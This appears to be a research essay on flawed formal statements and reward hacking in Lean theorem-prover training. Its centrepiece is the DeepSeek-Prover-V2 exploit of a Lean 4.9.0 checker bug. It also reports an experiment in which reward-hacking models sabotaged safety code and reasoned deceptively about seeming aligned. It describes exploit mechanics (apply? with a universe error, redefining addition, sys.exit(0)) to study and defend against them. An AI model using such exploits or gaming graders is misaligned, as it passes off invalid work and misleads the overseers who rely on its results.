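A vacuous statement has hypotheses that can never all hold, like the four-squares theorem restricted to natural numbers below zero. Real examples can be harder to spot. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes one from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The original problem was about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N, and the Lean version included the hypothesis that no natural number below N is a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word and the hypothesis can never hold.

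Other statements are trivial because Lean gives every arithmetic operation an answer, even where mathematicians would leave it undefined. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0 and 1/2 = 0, because subtraction stops at zero and division discards the remainder. Suppose someone wants to state that 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ is always less than 1, but forgets to specify that the fractions are real numbers. Lean treats them as natural numbers, so every term is 0 and the theorem reduces to 0 < 1.

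A third kind of statement is false because of a slip. In a 1991 competition problem, the task is to mark the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in a plane and prove that there are at least 1,991 marked points. CombiBench's first version left out the requirement that the 997 points be different, so its statement is false when they all coincide and there is only one midpoint.

Vacuous and trivial statements have valid proofs, so an honest prover earns a reward of 1 for each without proving anything the statement's author cared about. A false statement has no valid proof, so a prover can earn the reward only through an exploit, unless the laboratory also rewards disproofs.

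Vacuous and trivial statements also affect training differently from false ones. GRPO gives rare successes the most weight, so the model learns most from vacuous and trivial statements whose flaws it rarely notices. A false statement has no effect until an attempt triggers a bug in the checker. That attempt then counts as a rare success however good the model has become, because no honest proof of a false statement can succeed. If the checker has a bug, false statements are therefore more dangerous to leave in a training set than vacuous or trivial ones.

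### A contradiction in miniF2F

One bad statement caught two prover teams out. It comes from miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 competition-style problems, and reads as follows in Lean:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

The original problem is about the fourth root of 11, but Lean treats the exponent 1/4 as division of natural numbers, which by convention rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ = 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis `h` reduces to 1 = 1/5. This is false, so the statement is vacuous.

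In the forum thread *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved this theorem with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with False. Kimina-Prover, a rival system, hadn't solved it. Zhu suggested that DeepSeek's model may have learned to recognize and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning.

Zhu's suggestion is plausible, given how much weight a rare success gets, but a single benchmark problem is thin evidence. The problem was also in the test set, so it shows what the trained model does, not what it was rewarded for in training. The model may also have found the contradiction without looking for mistakes, since Zhu noted that a single command to simplify `h` proves the theorem, and a prover might routinely simplify its hypotheses. The use of `exfalso` counts somewhat in favor of Zhu's suggestion. Counting how many rewarded proofs in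 DeepSeek's training logs relied on contradictory hypotheses could settle the matter.

### How common are they?

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited the proofs that the developers of three provers had released. They inspected the axioms behind each proof, scanned for banned tactics, looked for counterexamples by testing the negation, and scored how well each formal statement matched its source. The axiom check covered 635 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None used `sorry`, and the only extra axioms were those for trusting Lean's compiler, which 11 of Kimina's proofs needed. (For the third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the released "proofs" of miniF2F were just the problem statements with `sorry` after them.)

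The statements did worse than the proofs. On DeepSeek's miniF2F test set, the audit rated 15.2% of items as misaligned with their sources. This figure relies on SBERT, a model that turns texts into vectors so that a program can measure their similarity. That measure is crude for mathematics, because reversing an inequality changes only one character but can make a true statement false. Yang and colleagues point out that their rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one from expert annotation, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different statements.

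A misaligned statement also isn't necessarily easy to prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, that Google DeepMind maintains. An audit of 100 statements that weren't open problems found 14 that were misaligned. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than intended. So a laboratory that took 14% as the share of worthless rewards would overestimate it several times over, at least for this set.

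Unprovable statements lower a prover's score. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran two provers on 20 problems with provable defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek's smaller model solved three and Kimina's solved two. Weak statements raise the score, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a repaired version of ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook exercises. If a benchmark contains both kinds of error, they can partly cancel out, and its overall pass rate won't show either.

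The problem is worse when a model writes the statements as it goes. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 formal statements whose proofs Lean had accepted. It classified 73.6% as true and nontrivial but estimated that only about 43% were faithful. That estimate is rough because it comes from one person's reading of 45 examples. For one problem whose answer was 129, the formal statement was that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

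### Solving the wrong open problem

In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Problem 124 on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two 1997 problem collections, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the later collections.

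Whether this was a misformalization depends on which text one compares the Lean statement with. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* calls it one because the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended. Bloom called the formalization correct for a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof didn't use. So faithful(s) may have no definite value until someone specifies which text s should be faithful to.

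A misformalization can originate in the source. Of the 291 misformalizations that contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed, 252 were translation errors, 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 came from mistakes in the source or in how people had repeated it. Erdős Problem 728 is one of the 16. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), when an AI proof arrived in January 2026, the website's wording was so vague that nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Aristotle produced another proof two days later, and people then accepted the problem as solved.

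Counting solved problems is also harder than counting accepted proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace those nine statements to seven problems, four of which the system unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the answer depends on what "density" means. The system disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open.

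A missing hypothesis can make a famous conjecture easy to refute. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) found that one version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in Formal Conjectures didn't require spaces to be Hausdorff, which means that any two distinct points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians normally take this condition for granted. Without it, some spaces that nobody had in mind become counterexamples, and a contributor has since written one out in Lean. A prover that earned points for disproofs could have earned one here with a valid argument.

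### Specifications that almost any program meets

In program verification, the formal statement is a specification, and the theorem is that a program satisfies it. The same mistakes occur in specifications. If a specification begins "if the input list has negative length", every program satisfies it. If a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but not to have the same elements as the input, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

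Niels Voss gave a less obvious example in the thread *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025). Suppose a homework assignment asks for a program that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n. A student can prove that a suitable function exists without constructing one, then use Lean's `partial` keyword to define a function that loops forever. The program has the required type, which guarantees that any output is a prime greater than n, but it never returns anything. GasStationManager, who runs a website for verified programming challenges, bans `partial` in submissions for this reason.

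A worthless proof about a program matters more than one in an exercise, because someone may run the program. GasStationManager worried that a model might claim to have proved that its code does one thing when it does another, and that people would trust the code because of the proof. Engineers have long had to deal with this problem. The team that verified the seL4 operating system kernel, for instance, revised its specifications many times to match the behavior it wanted.

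A model that writes its own specification or axioms can also choose which mistakes they contain. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) uses the term "formalization gaming" for when a model exploits the fact that a proof can be valid even if the formal statement is not a faithful translation.

### Changing what the symbols mean

A model that can't edit the statement may still be able to change its meaning. Jason Rute gave this example, which takes two lines:

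```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean read the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication. The theorem then means that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, but Lean still displays it as 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, passes lean4checker and depends on no suspicious axioms. The kernel has made no mistake, since it receives only the operation that the plus sign stands for, not the sign itself.

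If the dataset's statement used ordinary addition, a model that redefines addition hasn't proved it, so this is an exploit and not a valid proof of a bad statement. Adamczewski and Bloom list redefinition among the attacks that Comparator blocks by comparing definitions with a trusted copy.

The defense is harder to apply when the prover has to supply part of the statement, as in problems that require an answer. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of filling in the blank in 1/2 × 2 = ?. The equation is true with the rational number 1, but also with the natural number 0, because Lean then treats the whole left side as natural numbers and 1/2 becomes 0. Since the choice of answer can change what the statement means, the collection declares the answer's type in advance. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* also fixes the answer itself where it can. For example, one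 open problem in quantum theory is to find the largest number of measurement bases with a certain property, and the repaired version states the conjecture that this number is 3 in dimension six. The paper leaves out problems that would be pointless if the answer were fixed.

### Tests and their blind spots

Two tests use only Lean. One is to try to prove False from the hypotheses, and the other is to try to prove the negation of the whole statement.

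| Statement | Honest prover's reward | Can proving False from the hypotheses expose it? | Can proving the negation expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 1 | Yes | No, because the statement is true |
| Trivial by convention | 1 | No | No, because the statement is true |
| False by a slip | 0 | No, because some case satisfies the hypotheses | Yes |

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a version of the first test for statements that already have a proof. This version replaces the conclusion with a placeholder that has no properties defined in Lean, then runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The one-line proof of the four-squares theorem would fail this test.

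The test would miss some vacuous proofs, though. A proof might split the conclusion into two parts and use the contradiction in each. The placeholder can't be split, so the proof breaks and the test reports no problem. The test also flags some good theorems. A natural way to state that √2 is irrational is to assume that x² = 2y² for whole numbers x and y, with y not zero, and conclude False, so the hypotheses are supposed to be contradictory. *Beyond LLM Judge* deliberately makes its checks strict and accepts such false alarms.

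The negation test works well when a small counterexample exists. Voss refuted a statement about prime numbers in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark, by trying p = 2. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on Formal Conjectures to attempt both proofs and disproofs, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations. But if either test finds nothing, the statement may still be vacuous or false in a way that is hard to prove.

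Neither test can detect a trivial statement that is simply true. Someone has to compare the statement with its source. Language models can do much of this comparison, with mixed results. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labeled errors in a challenge set, but about three-quarters of its warnings were wrong. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a system using newer models judged whether Lean projects covered the definitions and theorems of the papers they formalized, and it was right on about 92% of 98 items. For a laboratory with plenty of training data, false alarms are less of a problem than missed errors, because it can discard every flagged statement.

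Models may miss the errors that other models make. *Beyond LLM Judge* added its vacuity check because of a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. A translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics looked faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other. *M2F* (2026), which formalizes textbooks and papers, uses models only for triage and relies on a human expert to approve statements, because the models that review them may fail in the same ways as the model that wrote them.

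Experts also miss errors. Outside specialists audited Formal Conjectures before its release in 2025, and human reviewers check every contribution, yet contributors have had to fix hundreds of statements. Expert review is also too slow for training, since reading AlphaProof's 80 million formal statements at one minute each would take about 670 years of full-time work. It is feasible for a benchmark, and Bloom reviewed all 18 machine-translated statements in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

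### Has the prover done what it was asked?

The argument for the prover is that a careful mathematician, given only the Lean text, would have proved the same thing. *Formal Conjectures* similarly says that systems prove its benchmark's statements "as written", so a mistranslation affects how faithful the statement is to the original problem, not whether the proof is valid.

A vacuous theorem also does little harm inside Lean. To apply the faulty four-squares theorem to a number, a user would first have to prove the number is less than zero. The harm comes when a person reads the theorem's name, sees that Lean accepted it, and believes the real theorem has a proof.

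The proof may even help people find the mistake in the statement, since a proof that openly uses a contradiction exposes it. Zhu could tell that mathd_algebra_275 was broken because DeepSeek's proof went directly to the contradiction, and the maintainers of Formal Conjectures find many of their mistakes by reading proofs and disproofs from AI systems.

But this works only if someone reads the proof, and in training nobody reads most of them. It also matters whether the prover detected the flaw. If it simplified a hypothesis and the goal happened to disappear, it may have had nothing to report. If its reasoning identified the hypothesis as impossible and it submitted only the proof, it withheld something the statement's author would obviously want to know. A prover that does this hasn't met the request of someone who asked for a proof of the four-squares theorem. The reward is 1 whether or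 not the model reports the flaw, so it gives the model no incentive to report it.

A laboratory could reward provers for reporting vacuous statements. Suppose an ordinary proof earns 1, and a proof of False from the hypotheses, submitted under a separate label, earns 1.1. Lean can check both. Any prover that uses a contradiction in the hypotheses to prove the conclusion could earn more by submitting the contradiction itself, so hiding it would no longer be optimal. Theorems that are meant to derive a contradiction, such as the irrationality of √2, would need an exemption. Another label could reward valid disproofs of false statements.

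Trivial statements don't allow this, because Lean's logic doesn't distinguish "0 < 1" from a theorem that someone meant to write. A prover that sees only the Lean text can only guess that the author wanted something else. If it also receives the original problem, it can point out the mismatch, but Lean can't check whether the prover is right. The laboratory would have to pay for a person or another model to judge that, and the reward would lose the exactness that made a proof checker attractive.

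## Does the optimal policy predict what training produces?

How much a checker bug matters in practice depends on how far training moves a model toward policies that exploit it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the best-documented case so far. Its checker had a flaw that the model could have used to earn the reward on practically any theorem. The model found the flaw but used it only occasionally.

### An unexpected skill

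Ren and colleagues trained two versions of the prover, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, and rewarded the proofs that Lean 4.9.0 accepted. Each version could write the Lean proof directly or, in a second mode, reason in ordinary language first. They first reported, in April 2025, that the large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from an undergraduate mathematics competition.

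A paragraph titled "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" reported that the 7B model, writing proofs directly, had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had not, raising the combined total to 62. The 7B model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, while the 671B model never did. Ren and colleagues interpreted the use of this function as a technique for problems about finite sets.

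The scores in the same report already looked odd:

| Model and mode | PutnamBench problems solved | ProofNet test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 23 | 24.7% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 11 | 29.6% |
| 671B, direct | 16 | 31.2% |
| 671B, with reasoning | 49 | 37.1% |

All the figures allow 1,024 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, reasoning and larger size both help. On PutnamBench, the small model solved 23 problems without reasoning and 11 with it. It also beat the large model when neither used reasoning. If its proofs of the 13 extra problems were all bogus, its score without reasoning would drop to 10, close to its score with reasoning. Nobody has published how many of the 13 were bogus, so this is only suggestive.

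### How a failed search passed for a proof

The day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out in the Lean forum's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* that both of the 7B model's sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` is meant for human users. It searches the library for theorems that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can keep working.

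Lean normally warns about `sorry`, and even in version 4.9.0 it did so for a simple proof consisting of `apply?` alone. The warning disappeared when the proof had a second peculiarity. Thomas Zhu reduced the trick to three lines:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and `Type*` leaves the level unspecified. As a result, Lean can't finish adding the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems it has accepted, and should report an error. But `apply?` had filled its gap with a special kind of `sorry` that Lean uses after it has reported a problem, and Lean suppresses later messages about such a proof so that one problem doesn't produce many messages. Here Lean had not reported an earlier problem, so it printed no error or warning at all, even though the theorem `f` did not exist. `Cardinal.toNat`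 has the same effect as `Type*` because the size of a set also belongs to a universe.

Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that its checking script relied on Lean's messages and that the new version's probably did too. Such a script accepts a proof if Lean returns no error message. Others made the same mistake, including Auguste Poiroux, who reran all the released miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and initially reported no problems.

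The flaw was in Lean's front end and was not a soundness bug in the kernel. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviewed the checks that might have caught it. Building the files would not have caught it. Neither would lean4checker on its own, because Lean had never stored the theorem for it to recheck. The command `#print axioms` would have caught it by reporting that no such theorem existed.

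Accounts differ on when Lean's developers fixed the flaw. Tests in the forum thread found it only in version 4.12.0 and earlier, while *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* says it affected versions before 4.20.0. The later date may reflect a related problem. The proofs with a hidden `sorryAx` that Vamshi and Yang reported in August 2026 came from the 7B model, which they ran on PutnamBench with Lean 4.15.0. With ordinary sampling, they discarded 4 apparent successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. With their tree search, they discarded 11 and 19, but they decline to attribute the difference to the search. So the model still wrote such proofs more than a year later, in a newer version of Lean.

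### Three known cases and a revised paper

Forum members identified three bogus proofs. Two were the appendix's sample solutions to Putnam problems from 2005 and 2007. The third was among the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had released. It was for a true theorem, that if n nonnegative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The proof reduced this to the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means and then called `apply?`. The other 438 solutions passed an axiom check.

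The evidence for the three is uneven. The 2005 proof produces no warnings or errors in Lean 4.9.0, as the explanation predicts. Nobody in the thread could get the 2007 proof to compile as printed, and Zhu suspected that the paper had garbled the proof's indentation.

DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to posts in the thread that August, DeepSeek acknowledged in the new version that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, but still said that the 671B model had not. The released files no longer included the bogus miniF2F proof, and the results table credited the prover with 17 of 18 problems in that category instead of 18.

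The headline score on PutnamBench also fell, from 49 to 47, because two of the formal statements had small mistakes that made them much too easy. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, ran all 49 of the large model's proofs through SafeVerify, and every one passed. Tsoukalas then read the proofs and found the mistakes. The 47 that *Goedel-Prover-V2* later tried to beat therefore corrects for bad statements, as in case 4, and not for exploits.

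### Did training reward the exploit?

Running the proofs showed that they were invalid and that DeepSeek had counted them as successes, but not how the model came to write them. Zhu at first thought that the combination of `apply?` with a universe problem was a coincidence. Once it was clear that `Cardinal.toNat` caused the same problem, and that the model had introduced it "completely out of the blue", Zhu concluded that the model had discovered and exploited the flaw. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests more cautiously that the small model might have learned the trick while the large one did not. Testing ruled out another idea in the thread, that `apply?` hid errors by flooding the checker with hundreds of suggestions. The checking interface had passed on every message it received, but Lean had never issued the warning.

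The bogus miniF2F proof probably came from the training curriculum, which used a small 7B prover, although a commenter inferred from the revised table that the 671B model had written it. The original report says the curriculum had solved 90.2% of the miniF2F validation problems (220 of 244). The table marks two further problems that the 671B model solved later, and both are in a different competition category from the bogus proof.

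If so, it could have affected training as well as test results. During the curriculum, the researchers repeatedly sampled proofs of unsolved problems and added those that Lean accepted to the next model's training data, a method called expert iteration. Any bogus proof that Lean accepted would have become an example to imitate. The small model also went through reinforcement learning with the same one-or-zero reward, but that stage was meant for the mode with reasoning, whereas the suspicious PutnamBench results came from the direct mode. The "skill" may therefore come more from imitating accepted proofs than from the reinforcement learning credited in the paragraph's title.

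This makes DeepSeek-Prover-V2 a likely instance of case 3, where the model encountered the bug in training and was rewarded for using it. Only DeepSeek's logs could confirm this. The feedback-based definitions require that information, which outsiders usually don't have. The reward fails Hubinger's definition, and no logs are needed to show this. Someone applying the intent-based definition could say that valid proofs were the right goal but a script implemented it badly. That description matches the repairs that people in the thread recommended, which were to use a newer version of Lean and to check that the theorem exists.

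### A bug the model hardly used

Jason Rute asked why the model didn't use `apply?` more if it could solve everything that way. An optimal policy would have "solved" all 649 PutnamBench problems that worked with Lean 4.9.0, but the 7B model got 23 in its best mode.

The gap is more striking given the number of attempts. If each attempt had even a one-in-1,000 chance of a successful exploit, 1,024 attempts per problem would have produced at least one on about 64% of the problems, or more than 400. If all 13 of the extra problems were solved by exploits and the chance was equal across problems, it would be about one in 50,000 per attempt. The chance surely varied, since exploits seem to have been more likely on problems about the sizes of sets, but it must have been tiny on most problems.

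The previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, provides similar evidence. It used the same testing environment, so the same trick was available to it, and its developers also trained it with feedback from Lean. Xin didn't notice `apply?` in any of its proofs. This was an informal observation, not an audit, but it suggests that the same reward, with the same optimal policies, produced one model that cheated and another that apparently did not.

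*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* draws a stronger lesson from the episode, that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The evidence doesn't show that they will find and exploit every one. GasStationManager makes the more careful claim that a model will use an exploit if it finds one while exploring, because as far as it can tell the proof is correct. This claim still doesn't specify how often that will happen.

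Several things could have kept the exploit rare. Leni Aniva guessed that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough for its outputs to collapse onto the exploit. The exploit also has two parts, and neither works alone. Without the universe problem, `apply?` triggers a warning and gets no reward, so the model isn't rewarded for partial progress and has to write both parts in the same proof by chance. That may be why the exploit turned up with `Cardinal.toNat`, which has legitimate uses in counting problems. Finally, Ren and colleagues chose reinforcement learning problems that the model could already sometimes solve, and on those an exploit has to compete with valid proofs.

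### Which optimum does training approach?

A simple model of learning makes the effect of that competition clearer. For one theorem, let a be the probability that the policy writes a valid proof at the start of training and b the probability that it writes an exploit. Both earn 1. Assume that each update multiplies the probability of every accepted text by the same factor. The ratio of a to b then never changes, and once all the failures have disappeared, the exploit's share of the outputs is

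b / (a + b).

| Theorem | Valid proofs at the start | Exploits at the start | Exploits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Hard | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |
| No valid proof within reach | 0% | 0.01% | 100% |

Training reaches an optimal policy in all three rows, since the final reward is always 1. But the policy in the first row is almost perfectly honest, and the one in the last row always cheats. Knowing which policies are optimal doesn't let us predict which row a prover will end up in, except where no valid proof is available. For the other two rows, we also need to know what the model tended to write before training.

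DeepSeek's results roughly fit this model of learning. On miniF2F, where honest proofs were plentiful, 1 of 439 accepted solutions was bogus. On PutnamBench, where honest proofs were scarce, possibly as many as 13 of the small model's 23 accepted solutions were bogus. But the model of learning is crude. A real network uses the same weights for all theorems, so a habit it learns on a hard theorem can spread to an easy one, and a real training run stops before the failures disappear.

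### What else a model learns from cheating

The bogus proofs were a nuisance for a benchmark, but learning to cheat had wider effects in an experiment that Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

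In one of the cheats, the submitted program calls `sys.exit(0)`. This ends the program before any test has run and returns exit code 0, which conventionally means success. DeepSeek's checker had the same sort of gap, because it treated the absence of an error message as success.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores also worsened on tests of misbehavior it had never been trained on. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, for example by weakening a tool for detecting cheating. When simply asked about its goals, it produced deceptive reasoning about appearing aligned in half of its answers.

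When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This technique, called inoculation prompting, also came up in the discussion of Turner's view of rewards as chisels.

The checker was the same with and without the permissive prompt, so cheating was optimal in both runs, and Hubinger's definition has no obvious way to distinguish them. The definitions based on feedback do little better, because the log contains many rewarded cheats in both cases. The intent-based definition comes closest to distinguishing the runs, because the reward agreed with the model's instructions when the permissive prompt was present and conflicted with them when it was absent. This conflict seems to have carried over to other tasks more than the cheating itself did.

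The experiment is weaker evidence of how often models discover such cheats, since the researchers supplied the knowledge and selected the vulnerable environments. A prover that writes only Lean proofs would have little opportunity to sabotage anything. But a laboratory may train one general-purpose model on theorem proving, programming and conversation, and a habit the model learned from a faulty proof checker could then appear in its other tasks.

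### Does the model come to pursue the reward?

A prover that has picked up `apply?` as a habit stays near the behavior that training happened to reinforce. But a prover that works out what its checker accepts and aims for that would move to a new exploit as soon as it learned of one, so the set of optimal policies predicts its behavior much better than it predicts the habitual prover's.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) introduces a test that separates the two. Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader by fine-tuning it on invented documents that present the belief as fact, then check whether its behavior changes.

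Changing only the model's belief about the grader isn't enough to show that the model wants the reward. If the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary loops, and the model starts using them, it may want the reward or it may have inferred that users also prefer them. The documents therefore have to say that the grader rewards one thing and that users or developers want another. This method should also be harder for a model to defeat by recognizing a test, because the belief comes from training, not the prompt.

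Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later snapshots increasingly favored the grader over the people. This is the strongest evidence here for Hubinger's approach. If longer training makes a model give more weight to what its grader rewards, then the highest-reward behavior predicts the model's actual behavior better as training goes on, and a flaw in the grader is still worth fixing even if today's prover doesn't exploit it.

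Someone could run the same test on a prover. One set of documents would state that the checker accepts any proof containing a certain tactic but mathematicians consider such proofs worthless, and another set would state the reverse. A prover that used the tactic after reading the first set and avoided it after reading the second would be following the checker. The DeepSeek model's behavior doesn't show what it would have done in this test. Its repeated use of `Cardinal.toNat` looks more like a habit than a search for reward, since a prover that understood the flaw could have exploited it anywhere.

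*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning, which could help explain why training would push a model from habits toward seeking reward. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that earn reward in many environments over those that earn it in only one.

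Suppose every rewarded use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01, and a training run allows up to 1,000 rewarded uses of any one strategy. If all the problems are of one kind, the odds of a technique suited to that kind can grow by a factor of about 21,000, and so can the odds of the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the laboratory divides the run equally among ten kinds of problem, a technique that suits only one kind gets 100 rewarded uses, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7. The general strategy works on all ten kinds, so its odds can still grow by a factor of 21,000, and it could finish well ahead of the technique even if it started out a thousand times rarer.

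The prediction implies that a grader flaw is more dangerous when a laboratory trains on many kinds of task. It doesn't imply that varied training produces models that cheat, because honest reasoning is also a general strategy and benefits from variety in the same way. A definition that examines one reward at a time will miss this added danger, because whether a model learns to seek reward from its proof checker may depend on the other graders used in training.

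### Graders that reward a good style

Lean can't check proofs written in ordinary language, so labs that want to train models on such proofs often use another language model as the grader. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared having a model judge a single proof with having it pick the best of several candidates. Combining the two methods worked best when the graders could use millions of tokens.

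Mahdavi and colleagues also tried to improve the graders with reinforcement learning. The graders scored higher on judging proofs but became no more precise at recognizing solutions with a correct final answer. The researchers conclude that current models often reward a proof for its style or for following the expected procedure rather than for being mathematically valid.

That finding is about graders, and it doesn't by itself show a prover exploiting them. But it suggests why the optimum may be a more pressing concern with a learned grader than with Lean. A text that nearly triggered the flaw in Lean 4.9.0 earned nothing, and a prover could write millions of honest proofs without coming close to triggering it. If a learned grader gives a wrong proof slightly more reward for sounding slightly more rigorous, training can reinforce each small step, and the model never has to stumble on anything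 unusual.

Both graders fail Hubinger's definition because each has optimal policies that give invalid proofs. The definition doesn't distinguish between the flaw in Lean 4.9.0, which a prover would have to find by luck, and the flaw in the grader that rewards confident prose, which training already pushes the prover to exploit. The compromise definition, which takes the actual AI's abilities into account, does better here. A weak prover might pass it with Lean 4.9.0 and fail it with the other grader.
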